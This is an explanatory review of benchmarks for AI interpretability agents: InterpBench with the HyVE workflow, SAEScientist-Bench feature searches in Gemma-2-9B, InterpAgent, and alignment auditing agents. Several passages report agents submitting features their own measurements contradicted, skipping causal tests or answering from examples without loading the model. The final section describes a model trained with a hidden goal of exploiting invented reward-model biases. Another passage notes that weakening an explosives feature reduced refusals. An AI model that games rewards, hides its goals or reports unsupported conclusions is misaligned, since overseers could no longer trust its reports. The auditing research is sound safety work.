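Compiled transformers look very unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains new transformers to carry out the same programs. The training procedure inserts activations from one input into a run on another, in both the compiled model and the new one, and penalises the new model when the two outputs differ. It also swaps activations in the new model's components that have no counterpart in the program, and penalises the model if this makes its answer wrong. Without this second penalty, those components could carry out part of the computation unnoticed. The resulting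 weights look much more like those of an ordinary model, but each component in the circuit still corresponds to a known step of the program.

Khan and colleagues traced every component back to its step, wrote a short note on what it does, and gave it one of five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | MLP layer | 72 |
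| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP layer | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token, such as being "x" | MLP layer | 15 |
| Aggregator | Sums up several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

Since the labels come from the programs, the graders don't need to compare against a published analysis, which an agent is likely to have memorised. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* documents this risk, and the team left out InterpBench's two versions of indirect object identification because of it.

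Requiring known answers limits the benchmark to simple circuits. They average just under two components, the largest has ten, and they perform tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. The agent also starts with the list of components that matter, so the benchmark does not test whether it can find them.

### One component, step by step

The team's own agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), works on one component at a time. It first plans its observations, then writes code that reads activations or attention patterns without changing anything. It then states a hypothesis about what the component computes, which positions it reads and what it contributes to later layers. To test the hypothesis, HyVE plans an experiment that would support or refute it. The plan must include an intervention, such as ablation or activation patching. HyVE turns the plan into code, runs it and decides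 whether the result supports the hypothesis. It has up to five attempts to get the code working at each stage.

HyVE's instructions are to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. A refuted hypothesis goes back into the prompt with the reason it failed, and HyVE proposes a new one. After three rounds without success, it keeps the latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on. HyVE receives the five tags only after it has finished with every component, so they can't influence its hypotheses. It then assigns the tags and describes the task that the whole circuit performs.

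HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first examined the MLP layer in frac_prevs. The layer's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, while those outputs were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart from each other. HyVE hypothesised that the layer detects "x". To test this, it replaced the layer's output at an "x" with the output from another letter, and then did the reverse. The model's answer shifted almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed, with normalised effects of about 0.97 and 0.99. If the layer had been tracking something else, such as position, neither swap should have had this effect.

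HyVE was less accurate about the attention head. It correctly wrote that the head computes the running fraction, but added that the head attends preferentially to "x". The head gives equal weight to every position so far, because favouring "x" would make the fraction too high.

### Scores for four models

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four underlying models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

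| Model | Correct tags | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

A program checks the tags. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the descriptions, and the lower score counts. Both judges were also among the models being tested, but they ranked the four models in the same order on task descriptions, and human raters who did not know which model had written each description mostly agreed with them. Running the whole benchmark cost about $148 with Claude and $34 with Gemini.

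The tag scores are less impressive than they look because each tag applies to only one type of component, so knowing a component's type rules out some tags. An agent could score 64%, just below Qwen's 67%, by calling every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator, without running any experiments. The descriptions are a better test of understanding, and the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

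### Grounded hypotheses, sound plans and working code

An explanation can fail because the hypothesis does not follow from the observation, because the plan does not test the hypothesis, or because the code does not run. To distinguish these causes, the team rated HyVE's hypotheses and plans by hand for 10 tasks with 17 components. A grounded hypothesis is one that the observation supports, and a sound plan is one whose result would count for or against the hypothesis. Neither requires the hypothesis to be true. Code success is the share of attempts across the whole benchmark that ran without an error.

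| Model | Grounded hypothesis (out of 2) | Sound plan (out of 2) | Code success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

For each of the three proprietary models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses were fully grounded. Most of the trouble came afterwards.

The two-way swap on the MLP layer in frac_prevs is an example of a sound plan. The hypothesis was that the layer detects "x", and the plan was to change exactly that signal, with a prediction of the result.

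A plan for testing the attention head in the same circuit earned only partial credit. The hypothesis was that the head reads the "x" signals from earlier positions and writes the running fraction. The plan was to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the damage varied with the fraction. That would show that the head matters for the fraction, but the result could look much the same whether the head weighted all positions equally or favoured "x", so the test could easily have missed the mistake in HyVE's description. Forcing the attention weights to be equal and checking whether the answer changes would distinguish these two cases.

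The useless plan concerns a model that multiplies each number in a sequence by the sequence's length, turning 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18. One of its MLP layers supplies the length. The agent hypothesised that this layer "applies a non-linear transformation to each token", which is true of practically any MLP layer. It then planned to ablate the three most active neurons and check whether neuron 84 had an effect, but no outcome could have refuted the hypothesis. If the agent had hypothesised that the layer supplies the length, it could have patched in the layer's output from a longer sequence and checked whether the multiplier increased.

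A plan that could not prove the hypothesis wrong still produces code, numbers and a conclusion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that published code and results do not show that the design could have refuted the hypothesis.

GPT-5.4, by contrast, wrote the best plans, but its code failed more often than any other model's. Common errors across the models included tensors of the wrong shape, misused library functions and code that did not account for the marker at the start of each sequence. The 52% figure counts single attempts, and HyVE gets five per stage, so it does not mean that half of the experiments never ran. Still, GPT-5.4 left more components without a supported hypothesis than Claude or Gemini did, which Khan and colleagues attribute to code that failed during validation. Better tools should prevent many of these crashes. An incomplete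 plan is harder to catch than a crash because the experiment still appears to work.

The ratings of the plans are the least reliable numbers here. Agreement between the two human raters was only 0.37 on soundness, compared with 0.83 on the component descriptions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With 17 components, GPT-5.4 leads Claude by 8 points out of a possible 34. The LLM judges, who scored the plans on the full benchmark, also put GPT-5.4 well ahead, at 1.85 against 1.13 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. GPT-5.4's lead is therefore probably real, but the order of Gemini and Claude is uncertain.

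A model that reads its observations correctly may still design an incomplete test because it is looking for confirmation. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a psychology puzzle in which the player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and proposes other triples to discover the rule. Suppose the player guesses "numbers that go up by two" and the rule is "any increasing numbers". Testing 8, 10, 12 gets a yes but doesn't show that the guess is wrong. Testing 1, 2, 9 does, because it gets a yes even though it doesn't fit the guess. All eleven language models tested proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that broke it.

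Prompts that made the models consider opposites or alternatives helped. Among the six models that reason before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained less, from 73% to 78%, and all eleven models are older than those in HyVE. But such a prompt is easy to add. HyVE's prompt for the validation plan includes a question about what should happen if the hypothesis is correct, but none about what a rival hypothesis would predict. Adding one might have exposed the weakness in the plan for the attention head.

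### Right answers without a causal test

The team also tested the workflow with parts removed. Without the validation stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Without the observation stage, it fell by 10, 18, 4 and 2 points respectively. The full workflow also did better in 14 of 16 comparisons of tags and component descriptions. Both stages help, but the models kept most of their score without any causal test, and Gemini still described 69% of the tasks correctly without the validation stage.

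Khan and colleagues also compared HyVE with Claude Code, which they gave 31 of the tasks, the same underlying model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the same information, but no prescribed workflow. HyVE did better on tags and component descriptions, but both systems described 76.7% of the tasks correctly. Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it answered from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model under study.

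The tie is not surprising, because both agents could see up to five examples, and anyone who sees c, x, a become 0, 1/2, 1/3 has a good chance of guessing the rule. HyVE's final prompt also includes an instruction to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Task accuracy therefore largely measures how well a model infers a rule from examples, and a correct answer is only weak evidence that the agent understood the circuit. The comparison shows that Claude Code often skips causal tests when nobody prescribes them, not that it is unable to run them.

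Other agents skip tests too. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The agent stated a hypothesis but never designed a test for it in 53% of the transcripts, gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68%, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in these transcripts, so the exact percentages might differ with another labeller.

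The study also found that the scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variance in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. HyVE's gains look larger, but the two results are compatible because Ríos-García and colleagues compared two general-purpose scaffolds, while HyVE's scaffold requires the agent to plan an intervention for every hypothesis.

An agent can give the right answer without using the data. Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this in biology with newer models in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* They gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, then edited the data so that the evidence for the right answer either disappeared or pointed to a different answer. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 averaged 95% with the original data and 83% with no data at all. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing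 from the dataset and named it anyway. Only 41% of runs gave the right answer on the original data and also responded to both edits.

On ten questions about genes, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents were able to analyse the data, but their prior knowledge had apparently been overriding what they found. Zhang and Li also point out that a transcript cannot show whether an agent's answer depends on the data, because two agents can run the same analysis and give the same answer even if only one would change its answer when the data changed. Khan and colleagues did not try a similar test for circuits, in which an agent would see the same examples with a model that solves the task in a different way, to check whether its explanation changes.

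A test that uses an intervention is harder to pass by guessing because the intervention produces behaviour that the examples do not contain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". This suggested that the model first worked out the state, but it could instead have linked Dallas to Austin directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Someone who knew only that Austin was the right answer could not have predicted this.

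### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues used arithmetic to test whether HyVE works on a model that nobody built around a known program. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues had studied how Llama-3-8B answers sums such as 42 + 20 + 15 in a single step in *All for One* (2025). They found that computation at the last position in the text does not need the numbers until layers 15 and 16, where a few attention heads bring them in. The remaining layers then compute the answer at that position. Their reduced circuit still got 95.5% of the sums right with 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers removed.

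HyVE had to explain ten components: the five remaining heads, three later MLP layers, and two late heads (L26H3 and L28H18). Khan and colleagues had worked out reference roles for all ten by intervening on the model as it solved 99 sums. Of the five remaining heads, one mainly carries the first number, and removing it cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%. Another carries the second number, and the other three carry the third, two of them as backups.

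The two late heads and two of the MLP layers were included to mislead agents that rely on observation. The logit lens shows the correct answer in their output, so such an agent would conclude that they compute it. But removing any one of them leaves accuracy at 99% or 100%.

Three people rated HyVE's descriptions and took a majority vote:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
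| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best explanations on the benchmark, but here it often treated a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it. This may be partly because every component in the benchmark's circuits does affect the answer, so the mistake rarely matters there. HyVE's standard prompt also includes a line stating that the listed components are causally relevant to the task. If the team kept that line for Llama, it was misleading for four of the ten components.

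In Claude's work, the agent identified L16H1 as one of the backup heads because it had committed to a prediction that could fail. The head attends mostly to the third number, so HyVE hypothesised that it was a main carrier and predicted that removing it would reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not change. HyVE recorded the refutation and proposed that L16H1 takes over when two other heads fail. When it removed all three together, accuracy dropped well below the level with only the other two removed.

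This is one circuit with ten components, and as in the benchmark, HyVE did not have to find it. Finding the right circuit is hard, even with causal tests. The usual test scores a candidate circuit by replacing the activations outside it and measuring how closely the output still matches the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automatic methods in ordinary language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method, the higher-scoring circuit was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

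The score's reliability depends heavily on the choice of replacement. Geng and colleagues also made variants of a known circuit for comparing years. The worse variant got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements were activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Zeros give the remaining components inputs they rarely receive in normal use, and this affects some circuits less than others for reasons unrelated to the task. HyVE lets the model choose the type of intervention, so an agent that tests a component by zeroing it should repeat the test with activations from another prompt before accepting the result.

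## Reading the measurements when searching for a concept's feature

HyVE started from a list of components to explain. Researchers more often start from a concept, such as the Portuguese language, and must find the feature that represents it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave this search to ten agents. Most wrote sensible experiments, but they were less reliable at reading the results, and the features they chose were much better at detecting a concept than at steering the model towards it.

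### Searching a dictionary with texts

The model under study is Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model trained to follow instructions. Google has also released SAEs for it, called Gemma Scope, and those in the benchmark have 131,072 features per layer. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, including six languages, cats, gardening advice, tax filing and reports of clinical symptoms. Three concepts appear twice, once for layer 9 and once for layer 20.

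An agent receives a description of the concept and one tool. It sends the tool up to 64 texts that it has written, and asks either which features respond most strongly or how strongly certain features respond. If the concept is the Portuguese language, a good set of texts would include Portuguese sentences, their Spanish translations and English sentences about Portugal, since a feature for the language should respond only to the Portuguese sentences. The agent can use the tool as often as it likes within an hour, and then submits one feature. It has no internet access and cannot steer the model during the search.

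Each task also has an expert reference feature. Some of these, including the one for cats, come from public steering presets on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. The team selected the rest with its own curation procedure.

### Three scores

The evaluation uses texts that the agents never see. Each task has eight texts that express the concept, eight that are easy to confuse with it, and four unrelated ones. A feature's activation on a text is the average of its three largest token activations.

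The Rank score measures how prominent the feature is when the concept is present. Let $r_f$ be the feature's average position among all 131,072 features on the eight concept texts, where position 1 is the strongest, and let $r_{\text{exp}}$ be the same for the expert's feature:

$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$

A feature as prominent as the expert's scores 100. The Activation score measures selectivity:

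$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\; 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$

AUROC is the chance that a random concept text activates the feature more than a random control text does, counting ties as half. A feature that separates the two groups perfectly scores 100, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

For the Steering score, the evaluator adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests, such as explaining photosynthesis. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how much of the concept appears in each answer. Let $T$ be the average rating under steering. Let $C$ be the average without steering or the average with a random direction of the same size, whichever is higher:

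$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\; T - C)$

The factor of 25 converts a gain on the four-point scale into a score out of 100.

The overall score is the plain average of the three. Each agent attempted every task three times:

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
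| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

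The best agents come within about six points of the expert on selectivity but reach little more than half of the expert's Steering score. The gaps between the top three are smaller than the variation between runs. The agents also used different scaffolds, with Sol and Luna running in OpenAI's Codex and the others in Cursor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since the benchmark appeared in September.

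### Portuguese

Four of the Portuguese searches, all in layer 9, show how differently agents can handle similar evidence. The middle columns give the submitted feature's activation on texts that the agent wrote during its search:

| Agent | Portuguese | Spanish translation | Another control | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 26.33 | 1.80 | 0.00 (English translation) | 100 | 100 | 85.0 |
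| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 (French, about Brazil) | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 (English, about Portuguese) | 3.97 | 100 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.81 | 1.19 | 4.50 (English translation) | 0.08 | 41.7 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate feature for Portuguese on a description of a morning trip to a bakery, written in Portuguese, Spanish and English. This is a well-designed control because only the language changes. The feature responded more to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81), which is strong evidence against it, but Opus 5 submitted it anyway. In the evaluation, the feature did not respond at all to two of the eight Portuguese sentences, and steering with it never produced Portuguese. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 submitted the same feature.

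GPT-5.6 Sol was more careful. It first asked for the 80 strongest features on each of eight Portuguese passages, but the feature it eventually chose was not on any of those lists. It then widened the request to the top 500 and compared the most promising candidates on new texts. One candidate fired at 33.83 on a passage about Sunday mornings but at 0.00 on a request for a restaurant table. Sol rejected it because it could not be a feature for Portuguese in general. Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna all submitted that candidate, and it scored zero for steering.

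The feature Sol itself chose responded to both passages, with activations of 7.04 and 6.62. Sol then tested whether the feature detects single words or connected Portuguese. "Obrigado" alone gave 1.01, and extending it step by step into a full sentence raised the activation to 8.48. A list of Portuguese words gave only 2.58.

On the evaluation texts, every Portuguese sentence activated this feature more than any control did, so its Activation score is 100. Its Rank score is 3.97 because the feature is weak. Its average position was 642.6 and the expert feature's was 13:

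$100 \times \frac{2 \times 13}{642.6 + 13} \approx 3.97$

Position 643 is still in the top 0.5% of the dictionary, and Sol's feature steered slightly better than the expert's, at 88.75 against 85.00. Its overall score was lower, at 64.24 against 95.00, entirely because of Rank. The Rank formula is very steep, and a feature that fails to respond to a text gets position 131,072 for that text, so missing just one of the eight sentences in this task would limit Rank to 0.16. Sol's feature and Opus 5's therefore have Rank scores within four points of each other, although Sol's reliably makes the model write Portuguese and Opus 5's never does.

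Only Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 submitted the expert's feature. Sol and Opus 4.8 also measured it but rejected it. In Sol's search, it fired at 20.96 and 26.81 on two Portuguese passages but at 33.67 on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language. In Opus 4.8's search, it fired at 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil but at only 10.02 on a Portuguese one. The feature seems to respond partly to the topic of Portugal and Brazil, so both agents read their measurements correctly.

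### Acting on a counterexample

Opus 5 handled the same kind of evidence much better when it searched for a cat feature. One candidate fired at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat sleeping on a windowsill, slightly above the expert feature's 30.96. Opus 5 then tried phrases that contain the letters "cat" but don't refer to the animal. The candidate fired at 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", while the expert's feature fired at 1.27 and 0.00. Opus 5 dropped the candidate and submitted the expert's feature.

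Tan and colleagues conclude that the rejected candidate detects the substring "cat", but this may be wrong. The texts that the paper reports for this candidate all contain those letters, which is enough to rule out the animal but not to confirm the substring. In Kimi K3's search for Portuguese, a feature with the same number in the same layer fired at 35.33 on an English text about shopping at a market and at 39.75 on its Spanish translation, and neither text contains "cat". If this is the same feature, as the shared layer and dictionary size suggest, it responds to far more than the substring. Neuronpedia does list a "cat" substring feature in that layer, which one automatic labeller describes as "cat within words" and another connects with software such as Tomcat.

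GLM-5.2's search for a clinical-symptoms feature began just as well. It rejected one candidate that responded to anything medical, including hospital scheduling and the chemistry of a diabetes drug, another that responded to a headache but not to a sore throat, and a third that responded more to a customer's complaint about a damaged parcel than to real symptoms. It then tested its preferred candidate on the history of a healthy 55-year-old accountant, which contained no symptoms, and the feature fired at 70.25. The agent treated this response as negligible in its report and submitted the feature. When the evaluator steered the model with this feature and asked it to introduce itself, the model wrote that it was a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

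In both the clinical search and Opus 5's search for Portuguese, the agent already had the decisive measurement, so better controls would not solve the problem. This problem differs from the incomplete plans and crashing code in HyVE's runs. Writing down a rejection rule before measuring might help. A rule against any feature that responds more to a control than to the concept would have stopped Opus 5's Portuguese submission. But on Sol's texts, the same rule would also have ruled out the expert's feature, so an agent would still need to decide which controls matter.

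### What predicted success

More searching did not reliably lead to better features. These are averages per search for six of the agents:

| Agent | Texts written | Features tested | Went back for new candidates after testing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 38.9 | 32.0 | 17% | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 62% | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.2 | 13.6 | 37% | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 67.3 | 88% | 59.6 |
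| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115.1 | 20.2 | 65% | 57.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 13% | 52.3 |

Sol wrote the most varied texts, Opus 5 screened the most features, and Gemini went back for new candidates most often. Kimi K3 did relatively little of each but ranked first. GLM-5.2 searched in much the same way as Kimi and ranked ninth.

Tan and colleagues conclude that success depends on testing hypotheses rigorously. Their case studies support this, but their comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 does not. Across 60 searches, Opus 5 submitted the expert's feature 25 times, tested it but chose another 27 times, and saw it without testing it 5 times. Sonnet 5 submitted it 24 times, tested it but chose another 9 times, and saw it without testing it 21 times. Opus 5 was clearly more thorough, but the two agents' overall scores differ by only 0.4 points.

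Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 usually found the expert's feature but often did not choose it. It was among Opus 5's candidates in 57 of 60 searches and among Sonnet 5's in 54. Choosing a different feature was sometimes reasonable, as with Sol's Portuguese feature, but it usually lowered the score. On the 13 tasks where every agent submitted a non-expert feature at least once, those features averaged only 10 to 20 points for steering, depending on the agent.

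General ability may predict success better. Models rank in mostly the same order on the benchmark overall as on a general intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with a rank correlation of 0.8, but the comparison covers only four models.

### Why a selective feature may not steer

The design of the task probably explains the gap in steering. The agents could measure only what activates a feature, but the evaluator also scored the feature's effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that a feature rarely both responds strongly to a concept and steers the output well. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model in the same family, responds strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately produced a sentence about a teacher, which the team counted as no steering effect. Amplifying it a lot made the model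 repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 hardly responds to the words it promotes, but amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent story that mentioned hair.

Arad and colleagues tell the two kinds apart by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction, which gives a list of tokens that the feature should promote. They then amplify the feature once on a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and check whether any of those tokens becomes likely. Most features in the first half of the network had almost no such effect. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so both layers in SAEScientist-Bench lie in that half. The best detector in either layer will probably steer badly, although the Portuguese features that Kimi, Sol and Opus 4.8 picked in layer 9 steered well.

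Removing features that failed this check raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, on a scale from 0 to 2. The two- to threefold improvement in the paper's abstract is the filtered features' gain over lower scores from an earlier benchmark, not over the team's own unfiltered results.

Other studies also find that a feature's readability is a poor guide to its usefulness for control. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by how well their features could be described and by how well they steered. The two rankings agreed only weakly (a coefficient of 0.30, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none). When the team kept only the features that most changed the model's predictions, the agreement disappeared. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via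 Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the strongest statistical association with a behaviour is not the best way to select them for steering, but an agent that can see only activations has little other evidence to use.

Even a causal test may not be enough if the agent runs it in only one context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the logits changed. Few features pushed the output in the same direction every time. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text promotes whichever word is being copied. Such a feature can be easy to describe and necessary for the task, but the agent can't use it to steer the output in a fixed direction.

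### How fair is the expert comparison?

The expert's lead comes partly from how Tan and colleagues built the benchmark. For the features that did not come from steering presets, the curators checked candidates on the same texts that later produced the scores. Unlike the agents' scores, the expert's 98.92 for Activation is therefore not a result on unseen data. Somebody had already chosen the preset features for steering, and the agents had no way to test steering.

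The steering strength also differed. The expert features had a fixed strength for each task. For any other feature, the evaluator tried several strengths on five practice prompts and kept the one that produced the most target keywords, provided all five answers stayed coherent. Tuning should help the agents, but the coherence requirement could leave them with a weaker setting than the expert's, so the net effect could favor either one.

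The real-estate task shows that the expert's reference feature is not an upper limit. It scored 39 for steering, while the agents' two main choices scored about 90 and 94. But the answers produced with the agents' features barely addressed the user's request, averaging 1.1 out of 4 for following instructions, and between a third and a half of them were broken or badly repetitive. The Steering score does not measure either fault. An agent looking for usable control over the model should probably have rejected both features.

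Giving the agents a steering test during the search would be a fairer trial of what they can do, and it might close much of the gap with the expert. Grok 4.6 averaged 31.47 for steering, but counting only the best of its three submissions for each task raises the average to 46.00, which closes more than half the gap to the expert's 57.75. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the final scores to choose the best submissions, but it suggests that Grok often found a better feature and could not identify it as better.

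The benchmark also leaves out the vaguest part of the work, because the agents already knew which concept to look for, which layer to search and that one feature should represent the concept.

### Finding and explaining in two loops

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) presents InterpAgent, a system that uses statistical tests for much of the interpretation of measurements that the agents in SAEScientist-Bench did themselves. InterpAgent has one loop for finding features and another for explaining them, and a supervising agent passes requests to each.

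The finding loop starts with sets of prompts, such as 500 in each of several languages, and records every feature's activation on every prompt. It groups prompts with similar activations, then tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the rest. A feature passes if the difference is large enough to matter and statistically significant after correction for the thousands of tests. An LLM judge then reviews the evidence for the features that pass. Most of the selection still depends on this judge, which kept 18 of 2,453 features for the Romance languages and 6 of 3,394 for the Semitic languages.

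The features that remained did respond more to their own category than to random prompts. That is an easier test than telling Portuguese from Spanish, and it resembles the rule used to select them. A better check used a small transformer trained on Python code, in which human researchers had already identified four neurons that help close quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes, compared with about a day for the manual analysis. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotes, so prompts that contrasted the two kinds could not reveal it. An agent's choice of contrast limits what it can find, even when its statistics are sound.

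The explaining loop starts with a one-shot description of a feature. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar ones that should not, then measures the actual activations. Seven metrics score the description, including how well a language model can use it to pick out activating texts and how far apart the two sets of activations are. The agent looks at the metrics on which the description scored worst, revises the description and tests again. If two quite different descriptions score equally well, the agent reports that the feature has more than one meaning.

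To measure the gain, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the one-shot description against four refined versions by their average position on the seven metrics:

| Model | One-shot description came first | A refined description came first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

These figures compare four refined descriptions with a single one-shot description. If all five were equally good, a refined one would come first 80% of the time. The paper presents the figures as a consistent improvement, but Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%, and Claude's is 50 wins out of 60, where chance would give 48. GPT-4o mini's one-shot description came first more often than any single refined version. Comparing the one-shot description directly with the last refined one would be a fairer test.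 All three models are now old, and newer ones may refine better.

Individual cases are more persuasive. For one feature in Gemma-2-2B, the one-shot description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text is informal French, as the examples that activate the feature most strongly are. Prompts written for the best revision activated the feature 2.53 standard deviations more than the controls did, while those written for the original description showed no difference from the controls.

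However, the same case shows how noisy the measurements are. Two revisions with nearly the same meaning describe colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. One scored 2.24 standard deviations and the other scored −0.72, which means that the second revision's controls activated the feature more than its supposed matches did. The descriptions can hardly explain the difference, so it must come mostly from the particular prompts that the agent wrote. An agent that judges a description by one such result may discard a good hypothesis or keep a bad one. Repeating the test with new prompts would reveal the noise and cost little, since refining one feature cost $0.006 in total with GPT-4o mini.

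InterpAgent can also steer the model with a feature, but by default it does not use the results in its ranking. In one demonstration, amplifying a feature for Spanish changed "my name is Michael" to "my name is Carlos" and his place of study from Iowa to Costa Rica. In another, weakening a feature linked to explosives made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated one. These are a few selected prompts, so they show that some features found this way affect the output, but not how many do.

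## Choosing tools to find out what is wrong with a model

An agent searching for a Portuguese feature has a known target, but an auditor may have only the possibility that a model has a hidden flaw. The auditor therefore has to choose what to suspect, which tool to use and when to draw a conclusion. Researchers usually test auditing agents by planting a flaw in a model and counting how often the agent finds it.

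### One model with a hidden goal

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents that the company had developed while testing Claude Opus 4, which is now several generations old. The investigator agent had the vaguest task, to uncover a model's secret goal. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

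The model came from an exercise for human auditors, described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Researchers had taught it that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have 52 biases. The biases were invented, and the model's goal was to exploit them. Each bias can produce its own odd habit. In one run, the investigator used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. That finding was correct, but to win, the investigator had to identify the goal behind all the habits.

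A single investigator agent succeeded 13% of the time. Three of four human teams had found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%.

That is less than one might expect from pooling. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

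$P = 1 - (1 - 0.13)^n$

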